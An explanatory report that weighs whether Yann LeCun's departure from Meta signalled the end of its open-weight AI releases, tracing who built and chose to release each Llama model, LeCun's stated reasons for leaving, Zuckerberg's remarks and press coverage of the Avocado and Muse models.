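# Did Yann LeCun's departure signal that Meta was abandoning open-source AI?

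## The claim and the background it needs

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to found its AI research lab, and for years he publicly argued that anyone should be able to use and modify AI models. Meta put much of that idea into practice with Llama, a family of language models released from 2023 to 2025 that outsiders could download and run on their own computers. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving. The next month Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta might not let outsiders download its next major model, code-named Avocado. Some commentators linked the two events and concluded or hinted that LeCun's departure marked the end of open-source AI at Meta.

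People who took LeCun's departure as a sign that Meta was abandoning open-source AI were half right, since Meta now keeps its most capable models closed but still publishes others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open for download and held back the stronger Muse Wonder. LeCun's departure was weak evidence that Meta would do either, because he did not run the group that built the later Llama models and he disagreed with Meta mainly about what kind of AI to build.

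### How LeCun left

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to start a company. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) summarised the report the same day. LeCun was in early talks to raise money for work on "world models", systems that use video and spatial data, rather than text alone, to learn how the physical world behaves.

LeCun confirmed the plan in a memo to staff on 19 November and said he would leave at the end of the year. Bloomberg obtained the memo (Wagner and Griffin, *Meta AI pioneer LeCun announces exit, plans new startup*). In it, LeCun said the company would continue research he had pursued at Meta and at New York University, where he is a professor. He wrote that some uses of the technology would overlap with Meta's business but many would not, so an independent company could give it a broader impact. Meta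 would be a partner and would "have access to its innovations", though the two sides were still settling the details. The start-up took the name AMI Labs, after "advanced machine intelligence", LeCun's term for the research programme. Fortune (2025) reported that by December LeCun was arguing that Paris was the right place for it.

Neither the parts of the memo that Bloomberg quoted nor Smith's summary of the Financial Times report mentions open source among LeCun's reasons for leaving. The partnership also fits poorly with a resignation in protest, though it doesn't rule one out. People can fall out with an employer and still do business with it, and Wagner and Griffin's sources described plenty of friction. But evidence that LeCun left over Meta's openness would have to come from somewhere other than his announcement.

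### Open source, open weights and closed models

A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its licence restricts how they use it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's products or a paid interface. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) defined a closed model as one that Meta could tightly restrict and sell access to. eWeek's *'Avocado' Marks Meta's Pivot From Open Source* said developers would be unable to download the weights.

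Once thousands of people have copies of a model's weights, the company that published them can stop releasing new models but cannot recall the old ones. People who already have Llama would therefore keep it even if Meta changed its policy for later models.

"Open source" is an older and stricter term from software, where it describes programs that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, does not accept Llama's licence as open source. Its definition rules out licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of use. Under the Llama licence, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for separate permission, and every user must keep to a list of prohibited uses. The Initiative's 2024 definition for AI systems also requires developers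 to disclose enough about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which Meta has not done for Llama.

Journalists used the term "open source" differently. Peters, in *Meta might charge for a future AI model*, called Llama open source "depending on who you ask" and pointed to the Open Source Initiative. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) used the label without a caveat, for systems that "make their key components publicly accessible". The looser usage is more common, and Meta shares it. Llama was not open source in the strict sense, so the argument over LeCun's exit is about whether Meta would stop releasing its models' weights.

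### Meta's AI units

Meta had several AI units with different jobs and leaders, though much of the commentary treats its AI work as the product of one team headed by LeCun.

| Unit | Began | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR (Fundamental AI Research, at first Facebook AI Research) | December 2013 | LeCun to 2018; Joelle Pineau from 2023 to May 2025 | Long-term research |
| GenAI group | 2023 | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Products; built Llama 2, 3 and 4 |
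| Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) | June 2025 | Alexandr Wang | Division that builds Meta's current models |
| TBD Lab ("to be determined") | Summer 2025 | Wang | Team inside MSL that develops the largest models, Avocado among them |

LeCun stepped down as FAIR's director in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist, as the Dallas Express noted. Reuters also reported that he spent five years as director and seven as chief scientist. The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025) mistakenly said he had led the lab for 12 years. The error matters to the claim because it places LeCun in charge of FAIR when Meta released the first Llama in 2023, about five years after he left the director's job.

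The press identified Pineau, as well as LeCun, with Meta's openness. When she announced in April 2025 that she would leave, Fortune (2025) called her "the face of Meta's 'open-source' approach". Meta thus lost two prominent advocates of open models in one year. Pineau, who had run FAIR more recently than LeCun, left first.

Between the two departures, Meta reorganised its AI work. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to LeCun, as reported by The Decoder, Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Wang, to lead MSL. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Meta then split the division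 into four groups, with one each for research, products and infrastructure, and a fourth, TBD Lab, to pursue "superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than people. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, many of them at FAIR.

### What the commentators wrote

Few writers stated the claim outright. Mash Yang, the founder and editor of the Taiwanese technology site mashdigi, came closest in *Meta is secretly developing a new AI model codenamed "Avocado"*, published on 11 December 2025. In the subtitle, Yang asked whether a major change of strategy had followed LeCun's departure. He concluded that, from the departure to the emergence of Avocado, it appeared that Zuckerberg might be ready to break an earlier promise and lock Meta's most advanced AI "within his own walls". Yang treated the departure as one of several signs of a change, which he attributed to the troubles of Llama 4 and Wang's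 reported preference for closed models.

*Meta's 'Avocado' Frontier Model*, an unsigned newsletter from early 2026, makes a bolder version of the claim and reverses the causation. It says that Meta was "abandoning its open-source philosophy" and that this turn had reportedly contributed to LeCun's departure. It cites no source for the link to his departure, so it is a useful example of the claim but weak evidence for it.

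More often, writers mentioned the two events together and left readers to connect them. Rishaj Upadhyay wrote in Times of AI's *Meta's upcoming 'Avocado' AI model could be a part of effort* (December 2025) that Meta had told employees not to promote Llama, and that "on top of that" LeCun had left over strategic differences. Karissa Bell was more careful in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*, published the same month. She described LeCun as a proponent of open source, but listed his exit among "other shakeups" in Meta's AI groups, next to the layoffs at FAIR.

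The Deep View's *Meta's open-source era may be over*, a newsletter from the same month, echoes the claim in its title, but on LeCun it only repeats a CNBC report that the October layoffs had rankled him. A French newsletter, *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*, also covers his exit and Avocado together without attributing one to the other. Its author was not disinterested, since he ended by inviting readers to invest at least €100,000 in LeCun's start-up.

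Journalists covering the departure in November, before the Avocado reports, described a change they thought was already under way. In *Meta's Top AI Scientist Is Quitting as Zuckerberg's Spending Spree Sputters*, written for Futurism, Landymore contrasted Meta's earlier focus on research and open-source models with its new focus on commercially competitive products. He did not predict that the next models would be closed. Wagner and Griffin went further at the end of their story on the memo, writing that LeCun was a key supporter of open-sourcing, an approach that Meta "has publicly shifted away from". Theirs is the best-reported of these passages. If Meta had already shifted in public, LeCun's exit could hardly have been the first signal.

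Other commentators interpreted the departure differently. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, took it as a sign of how far Zuckerberg had moved from seeking the next innovation to copying ChatGPT. Dans, in *What Yann LeCun's Departure from Meta Means for the Future of AI*, discussed at length what the exit meant for research, Meta and the industry, but never mentioned open source. He saw in it a dispute over whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and a company that had lost patience for long-term research.

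The idea that open source was at stake was one interpretation among several, and it was usually only suggested. It was easy to accept because of how the press had described LeCun. The Dallas Express wrote that he had "championed" open systems such as Llama, and Reuters credited him with guiding the language-modelling research behind Meta's generative AI. A reader who thought LeCun had both built Llama and kept it open would naturally expect Meta to drop the policy when he left.

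### What the claim could mean

Commentators who link the exit to the closing of Meta's models could have any of three relationships in mind, and each needs different evidence.

On the causal reading, Meta closed its models because LeCun left and nobody else held the company to open releases. For this to be true, LeCun must have had real influence over what Meta released and kept it until late 2025. Meta must also have decided to close its models after he left, or at least after it knew he was going. Signs that Meta was moving towards closed models while LeCun still worked there would count heavily against this reading.

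The evidential reading is more modest. It holds that LeCun's exit was evidence of Meta's plans, whether or not it caused anything. An event supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LeCun had a 60 per cent chance of leaving if Meta was about to close its models and a 50 per cent chance if it would keep them open. The chances are close because in both cases Meta was spending its money on language models and he wanted to build something else. An observer who had thought closure 50 per cent likely should then have moved only to about 55 per cent on hearing the news. The exit would have been strong evidence if LeCun had left because he knew that closed models were coming. The unsigned newsletter alleges roughly this, so his reasons for leaving are central to the question.

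LeCun's departure and a retreat from open-source AI may also have had a common cause. After Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg brought in new leaders, gave them the resources and asked for models that could compete with those of OpenAI and Google. That reorganisation could have pushed out a scientist who doubted language models and, separately, made the company less willing to give its best work away. In that case, neither caused the other, and an attentive observer would have learned very little from the departure that they couldn't already infer from the reorganisation, which had been public since the summer.

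"Abandoning" open source is ambiguous too. It can mean that Meta stops publishing its best models, or that it stops publishing models altogether. Yang meant the narrower sense, since he was writing about Meta's most advanced AI. The unsigned newsletter's author used the broader one and declared that Meta no longer provided open weights. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described "growing speculation" that Meta might retreat from open models altogether, but reported that the company planned to release open versions of its new ones.

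The difference matters a lot to people who use these models, because a company that closes only its best model can still give researchers and small firms one they can run and modify themselves. How useful that is depends on how far the open model lags behind. After the release of Muse Spark Open, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked it as the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but behind the best Chinese ones.

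## Who built Llama, who chose to release it, and why LeCun left

A team at FAIR, the Meta research lab LeCun founded, built Llama 1, and Meta's GenAI product group built Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun worked on none of them, but he argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2. People who dispute the claim often say his exit could not have mattered for Llama because the models came from GenAI and not FAIR, but they are wrong about Llama 1 and leave out his support for releasing Llama 2.

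### Who built each version

LeCun explained who did what on Llama in a post on X on 27 November 2025, eight days after his memo to staff. According to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025), he wrote that a small FAIR team in Paris built Llama 1, the GenAI group produced the later versions, and his own contribution was to push for Meta to open-source Llama 2. He added that he had stopped leading FAIR in 2018 and had since worked on world models, planning and ways for machines to learn from unlabelled video.

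Meta's papers on the first three versions fit his account.

| Version | Release | Builder, according to LeCun | Affiliation on the paper | LeCun's place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | FAIR team in Paris | Meta AI | Not an author |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | GenAI group | GenAI, Meta | Neither an author nor in the acknowledgements |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | GenAI group | Llama Team, AI @ Meta | Not a contributor; in the acknowledgements |
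| Llama 4 | April 2025 | GenAI group | – | – |

Meta's information sheet for the first version of Llama, copied in Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card*, names "The FAIR team of Meta AI" as the developer. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on that version, gives its authors' affiliation only as "Meta AI". It has 14 authors. This agrees with a second summary of LeCun's post, Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), which puts the Paris team at about a dozen.

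*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) listed 68 authors under the GenAI group's name and thanked two of the group's executives, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, for their leadership. Six of the first Llama paper's 14 authors also signed the second, including Hugo Touvron, the first author on both. The acknowledgements thank four more members of the original team "who helped get this work started". The GenAI group therefore took over a FAIR project along with several of the researchers who had begun it. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the original 14 authors left Meta within months of publishing the first paper.

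*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), the third paper, gives no group affiliation, but Al-Dahle and Paluri are among its core contributors. The paper counts as a contributor anyone who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project, and LeCun is not on the list. The acknowledgements thank him, along with Zuckerberg, Cox, Al-Dahle and Pineau, for their "invaluable support". For Llama 4, the evidence is LeCun's post and his later account of how Zuckerberg treated the GenAI group after the model's release.

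Some reporters made the opposite mistake and, like The Star, wrote that LeCun ran FAIR until he left. Wagner and Griffin introduced him in November 2025 as a pioneer "who runs a research lab" at Meta, and Sherwood News called him the head of FAIR in an article about tension between Meta's AI teams. In a 2026 talk available on Dailymotion, LeCun said, "The big secret is I was not the leader of FAIR", and described himself as essentially a researcher. He had a senior title and could argue his case to Zuckerberg, but while Meta was developing Llama, he ran neither of the groups that built it.

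### Who decided to release it

Building a model, arguing for its release and deciding to release it are different jobs, and LeCun did only the arguing.

LeCun seems to have started pushing for open release before Llama 2. According to GZERO Media, in early 2023, when attention was on OpenAI's ChatGPT, he proposed releasing Meta's language model openly. The New York Times (2023) reported that Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company. The legal and policy teams also warned that Meta would take the blame if people with bad intentions used the technology. In late January Zuckerberg told executives he had made his decision. The next month Meta released Llama 1 to researchers, under a licence that barred commercial use.

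With Llama 2, Meta had to decide whether to go further and let businesses use the model. Two of its earlier open releases had already backfired, drawing rebukes from scientists and US senators, Fortune (2024) reported. The most detailed account of the debate comes from LeCun, who spoke in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said Meta's leaders discussed the question every week, and he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release. Zuckerberg finally told them, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

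LeCun was recalling events from three years earlier, but other evidence supports his main points. In November 2024, while still at Meta, he told Fortune that Zuckerberg had made the final decision, although he remembered the words differently ("Okay, we're just going to do it"). In the same article, Al-Dahle recalled that Zuckerberg had consulted people on every side of the question. Before the release, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the internal discussion was mainly about the "how" (The Decoder, 2023). How much LeCun's advocacy mattered is harder to tell, because only he and Zuckerberg are in a good position to know and Zuckerberg's public explanation didn't mention him. When Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg wrote that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023).

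Zuckerberg is also Meta's controlling shareholder, so LeCun could not force a release or block a decision to stop releasing models. LeCun was not the only senior person at Meta who favored openness. Paluri, whose group built the later models, told a Fortune conference in December 2024 that it was "ridiculous" to think of a world "where we enclose AI", and that progress in the coming decades would depend on an open approach (Fortune, 2024).

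This is a problem for the claim that Meta closed its models because LeCun was no longer there to stop it. Bosworth, Pineau and the GenAI group's own executives had also favoured openness. LeCun may still have been the most persistent of them, and his absence could matter to a chief executive who likes to hear every opinion. But Meta released both Llama 3 and Llama 4, and LeCun has not described playing a comparable part in those decisions.

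### The fall of the GenAI group

By November 2025 some of the other advocates had less influence too. Pineau had left in May, and the GenAI group had lost Zuckerberg's trust after Llama 4.

LeCun described its fall in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the published test results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different versions of the model for different tests, which made Llama 4 look better than any single version was. Zuckerberg was "really upset" and sidelined the group. LeCun said many people had already left and others would follow. He thought the product teams had fallen behind because they chose safe, proven methods over FAIR's newer ideas.

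LeCun was not neutral in the quarrel between his old lab and the product teams. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he probably knew about the testing second-hand. But the practice itself is not in doubt, because it became public almost immediately after the release.

The group's loss of power is a more plausible cause of a change in release policy than LeCun's exit. It came months earlier and affected people who had both built Meta's open models and defended them in public. But it doesn't show that Zuckerberg had turned against openness. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg was angry about the test results, and a company can replace a team that disappointed it without changing whether it releases the next team's models openly.

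### Why LeCun left

LeCun has explained his departure several times, consistently saying that Meta had committed itself to large language models (LLMs) while he wanted to build world models.

*AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reports that LeCun told a conference in December 2025 that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that research of his kind had to happen elsewhere. He was blunter in the Financial Times interview, where he called LLMs a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence and described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", or convinced that bigger language models would get them there. He suspected that some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop disagreeing in public, and he said that staying had become "politically difficult".

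The press paid a lot of attention to his remark in that interview that nobody tells "a researcher like me what to do". The remark may not have been a complaint about orders from Wang, his new and much younger boss, though it sounds like one. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* reported that, according to LeCun, Wang did not actively direct his work.

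At VivaTech, LeCun talked more about how Meta had reorganised its research. He said Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed his world-model project. Then in 2025 Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and FAIR had to work towards the new lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. Earlier that year, before LeCun left, several former employees had told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams over long-term research.

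LeCun gave a more practical reason at RAISE, another technology conference. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he again mentioned Meta's rush to catch up on LLMs but said the bigger issue was how well his work fit Meta's business. He expected world models to be useful for controlling industrial processes, running power plants and manufacturing drugs, and Meta does not sell to such businesses. This reason cannot be wholly an afterthought, because he had already told staff in a November 2025 memo that many uses of the technology lay outside Meta's business.

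In these accounts, LeCun did not give a plan to close Meta's models as a reason for leaving, though he commented separately on the company's open-source strategy in December 2025. He had an obvious chance to give that reason at VivaTech, when his interviewer, the journalist Steven Levy, observed that people no longer saw Meta as the company carrying the torch for open models. LeCun answered with a pun, "Carrying the PyTorch", after the free software for building neural networks that came out of FAIR. He did discuss openness in the same conversation, accusing Anthropic and similar companies of lobbying to make open source illegal.

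All this testimony needs to be treated with care, because LeCun had left Meta and was running a company founded on the premise that LLMs are not enough. In December 2025 he was trying to raise €500 million for it, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. Saying he left because Meta had bet on the wrong technology would help him recruit and raise money, whether or not it is true. He also had a reason to be tactful about other grievances, because Meta was going to be a partner. At VivaTech he said he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth. That he didn't blame closed models is therefore evidence against the claim, but doesn't disprove it. He is more believable when he gives up credit, as he did for building Llama, or when other people were reporting the same thing before he left.

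### The dispute over FAIR's papers

By 2 October 2025, before LeCun left, Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg had reported in The Information that Meta now required FAIR to put its research through an extra review before publishing it. Six people familiar with the matter said some researchers saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share work outside the company. Meta was also pressing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Two people said the changes bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist.

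Meta denied that it was silencing anyone. "We have not prevented researchers from publishing", a spokesperson told The Information, in a statement that heise's *FAIR* quoted. The statement doesn't rule out a review that delays or discourages papers without forbidding any. The dispute may not have been LeCun's only reason for considering resignation. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* linked it partly to Meta's decision to make Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

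The reports concerned research papers, not the weights of Meta's models, and some coverage didn't clearly distinguish the two. Just after discussing Llama, heise wrote that, according to The Information, Meta wanted to stop making its AI work freely available. But heise's next sentence was about FAIR's researchers spending less effort on publishing their results.

Still, the publication dispute is the best evidence in LeCun's account for people who took his exit as a signal. His other reasons would have applied even if Meta had kept publishing its best models. Zuckerberg could have given away the successor to Llama 4 and still put FAIR to work on language models. LeCun would still have thought the technology a dead end, and power-plant operators would still not have been Meta's customers. But the worry behind the dispute, that sharing helps competitors, applies at least as strongly to weights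 as to papers, because a rival can run a model the day it is published.

The invented numbers from the earlier example can be used for a rough estimate of the difference. In that example, LeCun's exit raised an undecided observer's estimate of the chance that Meta was about to close its models from 50 to about 55 per cent. If the dispute raises LeCun's chance of leaving such a company from 60 to 75 per cent, the observer's estimate should rise to 60 per cent instead.

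Even that overstates how much his departure revealed, because the dispute became public more than five weeks before the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave. Anyone who saw tighter control of papers as a sign that closed models would follow could have drawn that conclusion from the new review policy in early October.

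## What Meta said and what the press reported before the first Muse model

Leaders of Meta's new AI division were discussing a closed model by July 2025, four months before the news that LeCun planned to leave. A year earlier, while promoting open models, Zuckerberg had said that Meta might not release everything it built. Meta therefore began turning towards closed models while LeCun still worked there. It is less clear when Zuckerberg made a final decision, because most press reports before April 2026 relied on unnamed people describing plans that could still change.

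### Zuckerberg's case for openness and its limits

In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that Meta could afford to give Llama away because, unlike the developers of closed models, it did not make its money by selling access to its models. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, recalled that the pitch also had outside developers improving Llama until it became the industry standard, as had happened with some of Meta's database software. Engadget later recalled that Zuckerberg also said "fuck that" about closed platforms that year.

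He had been more guarded in April, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". One of his reservations was about safety. He said Meta would not release a model that could do something harmful if Meta had no way to mitigate it.

His other reservation was commercial. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, and Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah". He thought it probably would help. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10 per cent more cheaply. He also did not want a few owners of closed models to decide what Meta could build, as he felt Apple and Google did on phones. He cited the Open Compute Project as a precedent. Meta had published its server and data centre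 designs through the project, other companies adopted them, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and prices fell.

But servers are infrastructure, and Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta did not publish the code of products such as Instagram. If a model became "more of the product itself", he said, releasing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think AI had reached that point.

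Bloomberg's sources described almost exactly that situation in December 2025, when they said Meta was building a model it could sell. A closed Avocado would fit an exception that Zuckerberg had described 20 months earlier, while LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and Llama was doing well. That doesn't mean Zuckerberg was already planning to use the exception. In the same interview, he complained that investors couldn't understand why Meta would give its models away and that they assumed it would later make them proprietary.

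Zuckerberg voiced these reservations three months before he published the essay, but some later coverage got the order wrong. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a republished TechCrunch article from July 2025, dated the interview to the previous summer, which would make the reservations look like second thoughts.

### The discussions of July 2025

Zuckerberg was emphasizing openness less in public by the time he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. The business site Quartz noted that his memo on superintelligence did not mention open source. Quartz also cited a New York Times report that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun was still arguing for open source on social media.

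The New York Times published a more specific report on 14 July, according to *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). Bangkok Post's *Meta's superintelligence lab weighs a major strategy shift* (2025) also carries the opening of the story. Two unnamed people said that Wang and a few other top members of the lab had met the week before and discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it did poorly in internal tests, and testing reportedly stopped once the new lab started work. BusinessGhana noted that the change was only under discussion and would need Zuckerberg's approval.

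Meta's spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta would keep "releasing leading open source models", had never released everything it developed, and expected to continue training "a mix of open and closed models". The spokesperson would not comment on Behemoth.

Siegler called this "bullshit", arguing that a closed model from Meta's new and very expensive lab would be a massive change from what Zuckerberg had promised a year before. He had a point, because although Meta had always kept some models to itself, it had become known for releasing its best language models, and it did not promise in the statement to keep doing so. "Leading open source models" could mean open models among the best in the world, or only models better than other open ones. Someone who took the statement at face value in July 2025 could not have told whether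 the next flagship model would be open.

Siegler also expected Meta to keep its most advanced models closed and to release older and smaller ones selectively, which is close to what it did in 2026. He made this prediction four months before LeCun's exit became news. He based it on Llama 4's failure and his suspicion that competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Llama to build better models than Meta's own.

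The leaks may have overstated how far the discussions had gone. Siegler suspected that people inside Meta who opposed a closed model were talking to reporters to put pressure on the company. If so, they had a reason to exaggerate. But Meta did not deny that the discussions had taken place, and two weeks later Zuckerberg gave reasons for keeping some models closed.

### The letter and the earnings call

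On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a published letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible. He added that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The next day, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

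An analyst asked Zuckerberg about this a few hours after the letter appeared. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he answered that he did not think "our thinking has particularly changed". He said Meta would continue to share leading open models but, as before, would not share everything. He gave two reasons for holding models back. One was the safety concern from his letter. The other was that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, so Meta would "wrestle with" whether releasing them was useful or "primarily helping competitors".

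The second reason was a real change from 2024. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg had said he hoped that much larger models than the ones Meta was then releasing would be open too, subject to his reservations. He had also played down the risk of helping rivals, because other companies had competitive models and Meta wouldn't be "giving away some kind of crazy advantage". By July 2025 he was treating size as a reason to keep a model closed and worrying about competitors. A company's largest models are usually its most capable, so a policy based on those concerns would tend to close the best ones first.

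He did not say that Meta had adopted such a policy. On the same call, he told investors that Meta was making progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while developing a new generation of models to "push the frontier in the next year or so". He did not say whether Meta would release those newer models openly.

These remarks are the strongest evidence that Meta's shift away from open models came before LeCun's departure, because Zuckerberg made them on the record and the decision was his. They weaken the claim that Meta closed its models because LeCun left. Meta may still have been undecided in July, and LeCun's departure may have influenced the decision later. But Zuckerberg was already giving commercial and safety reasons for withholding some models while LeCun was still at Meta and could object.

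There were more signs that autumn. Meta tightened its review of FAIR's papers, and Zuckerberg barely mentioned Llama on the October earnings call, according to Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* (2025). Two weeks after the call, the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave.

### LeCun's forecast

On 4 December 2025, at the AI-Pulse technology conference in Paris, LeCun said that Meta was rethinking its open-source strategy. He said it would still release a lot, but less systematically than before.

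He was still a Meta employee but had already announced his departure, so he had less reason than usual to defend the company. If he had thought Meta was giving up on open models, this was a good occasion to say so. But he did not work on the new models, and his forecast may have been partly guesswork. It still described Meta's next year more accurately than most of the following week's headlines.

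### What CNBC and Bloomberg reported about Avocado

CNBC reported on 9 December that Meta was working on a new frontier model code-named Avocado. According to eWeek's account of the story, *From 'Llama' to 'Avocado'* (2025), people at Meta had expected to release the model by the end of 2025, but the target was now the first quarter of 2026 because it was still in performance testing. CNBC's sources said the model could be proprietary. eWeek gives security and competition as the reasons, and mentions frustration inside Meta that Chinese labs had used Llama's design to build rival models.

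Meta's spokesperson told CNBC that training was "going according to plan" and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". This answered the claim about a delay but neither confirmed nor denied that Avocado would be closed. In July, by contrast, the company had said that its position on open source was unchanged.

Bloomberg followed on 10 December with a report by Wagner and Griffin (2025), which the Los Angeles Times titled *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech*. They stated as fact that Zuckerberg was pivoting the company towards a model it could make money from, that he was spending much of his time with TBD Lab, and that Meta's strategy had "shifted dramatically" after Llama 4. They were more careful about the release, writing that Avocado was expected in the spring and "may be launched as a 'closed' model". Their sources, who were familiar with the matter but would not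 speak publicly about internal plans, also described Wang as an advocate of closed models.

They also said TBD Lab was training Avocado partly by distillation, which means teaching a model to imitate the outputs of others. These included Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, all of which have downloadable weights. Meta was therefore using its competitors' open models to help build one it might not share. People inside the company had earlier complained that competitors did much the same with Llama.

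The CNBC and Bloomberg reports agree on the main point, but they may not independently confirm each other because the two outlets may have talked to some of the same people. At most, the reports establish that a closed release was a serious option in December and that Meta's new AI chief was said to favour it, but not that Zuckerberg had chosen it. The reasons they gave for a closed release were Llama 4's poor reception, revenue, competition and control, all of which predate LeCun's announcement.

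People may not have known about Avocado when LeCun's exit became news in November. The July reports were about dropping Behemoth for an unnamed closed model, and media outlets reported on Avocado in December, according to a later story carried by LexisNexis. The name may have appeared earlier, but if CNBC was the first to publish it, writers in November who already thought Meta was retreating from openness would have had to rely on the July discussions, Zuckerberg's letter and the troubles of Llama 4.

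### How "may" became "is ditching"

Many other outlets rewrote the two stories within days, and several dropped the uncertainty. Benzinga opened its 9 December article by describing a "decisive shift" away from Meta's open-source roots, but later wrote only that Avocado "may debut as a proprietary system". The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* credited Bloomberg but changed Bloomberg's "may be launched" to "is expected to launch". Chang and Hsiao's *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization*, in the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, credited CNBC and presented the shift as part of the news. eWeek wrote that Avocado "could" be closed, but ended by saying Meta was "betting heavily on a high-end, closed AI model".

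Other outlets presented the change as uncertain. Quartz wrote that Avocado "could" move Meta away from open source, Sherwood News (2025) wrote that it "might turn out to be" proprietary, and Engadget used "might not be open source" in its headline. Bloomberg's headline described a "tilt from open source", which was a stronger claim than the article's sentence about Avocado.

The bolder headlines turned out to be right about Avocado, which Meta released as a closed model in April 2026 under the name Muse Spark. The more serious mistake in these headlines was treating a report about one model as a report about everything Meta would release. Even if CNBC's sources had been certain that Avocado would be closed, Meta could still have openly released a smaller version or a later model.

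### From Davos to the eve of the release

Meta revealed little about its release plans over the winter. In January 2026 Bosworth, the chief technology officer who had argued alongside LeCun for releasing Llama 2, told reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the new lab's models were "very good". The team was "basically six months into the work, not quite even", he said in remarks carried by LexisNexis. In these remarks he did not specify which models he meant or who would be allowed to download them.

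A week or so later, on 28 January, Zuckerberg promised investors that Meta would start shipping new models "over the coming months". He expected the first ones to be good but thought it more important that they would show how fast Meta was improving. His opening remarks in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) do not mention open source. That is weak evidence of a change, because he hadn't mentioned it in his opening remarks in July either and discussed it then only when an analyst asked. His omission of Llama in January is more telling, because in July he had talked about its next versions.

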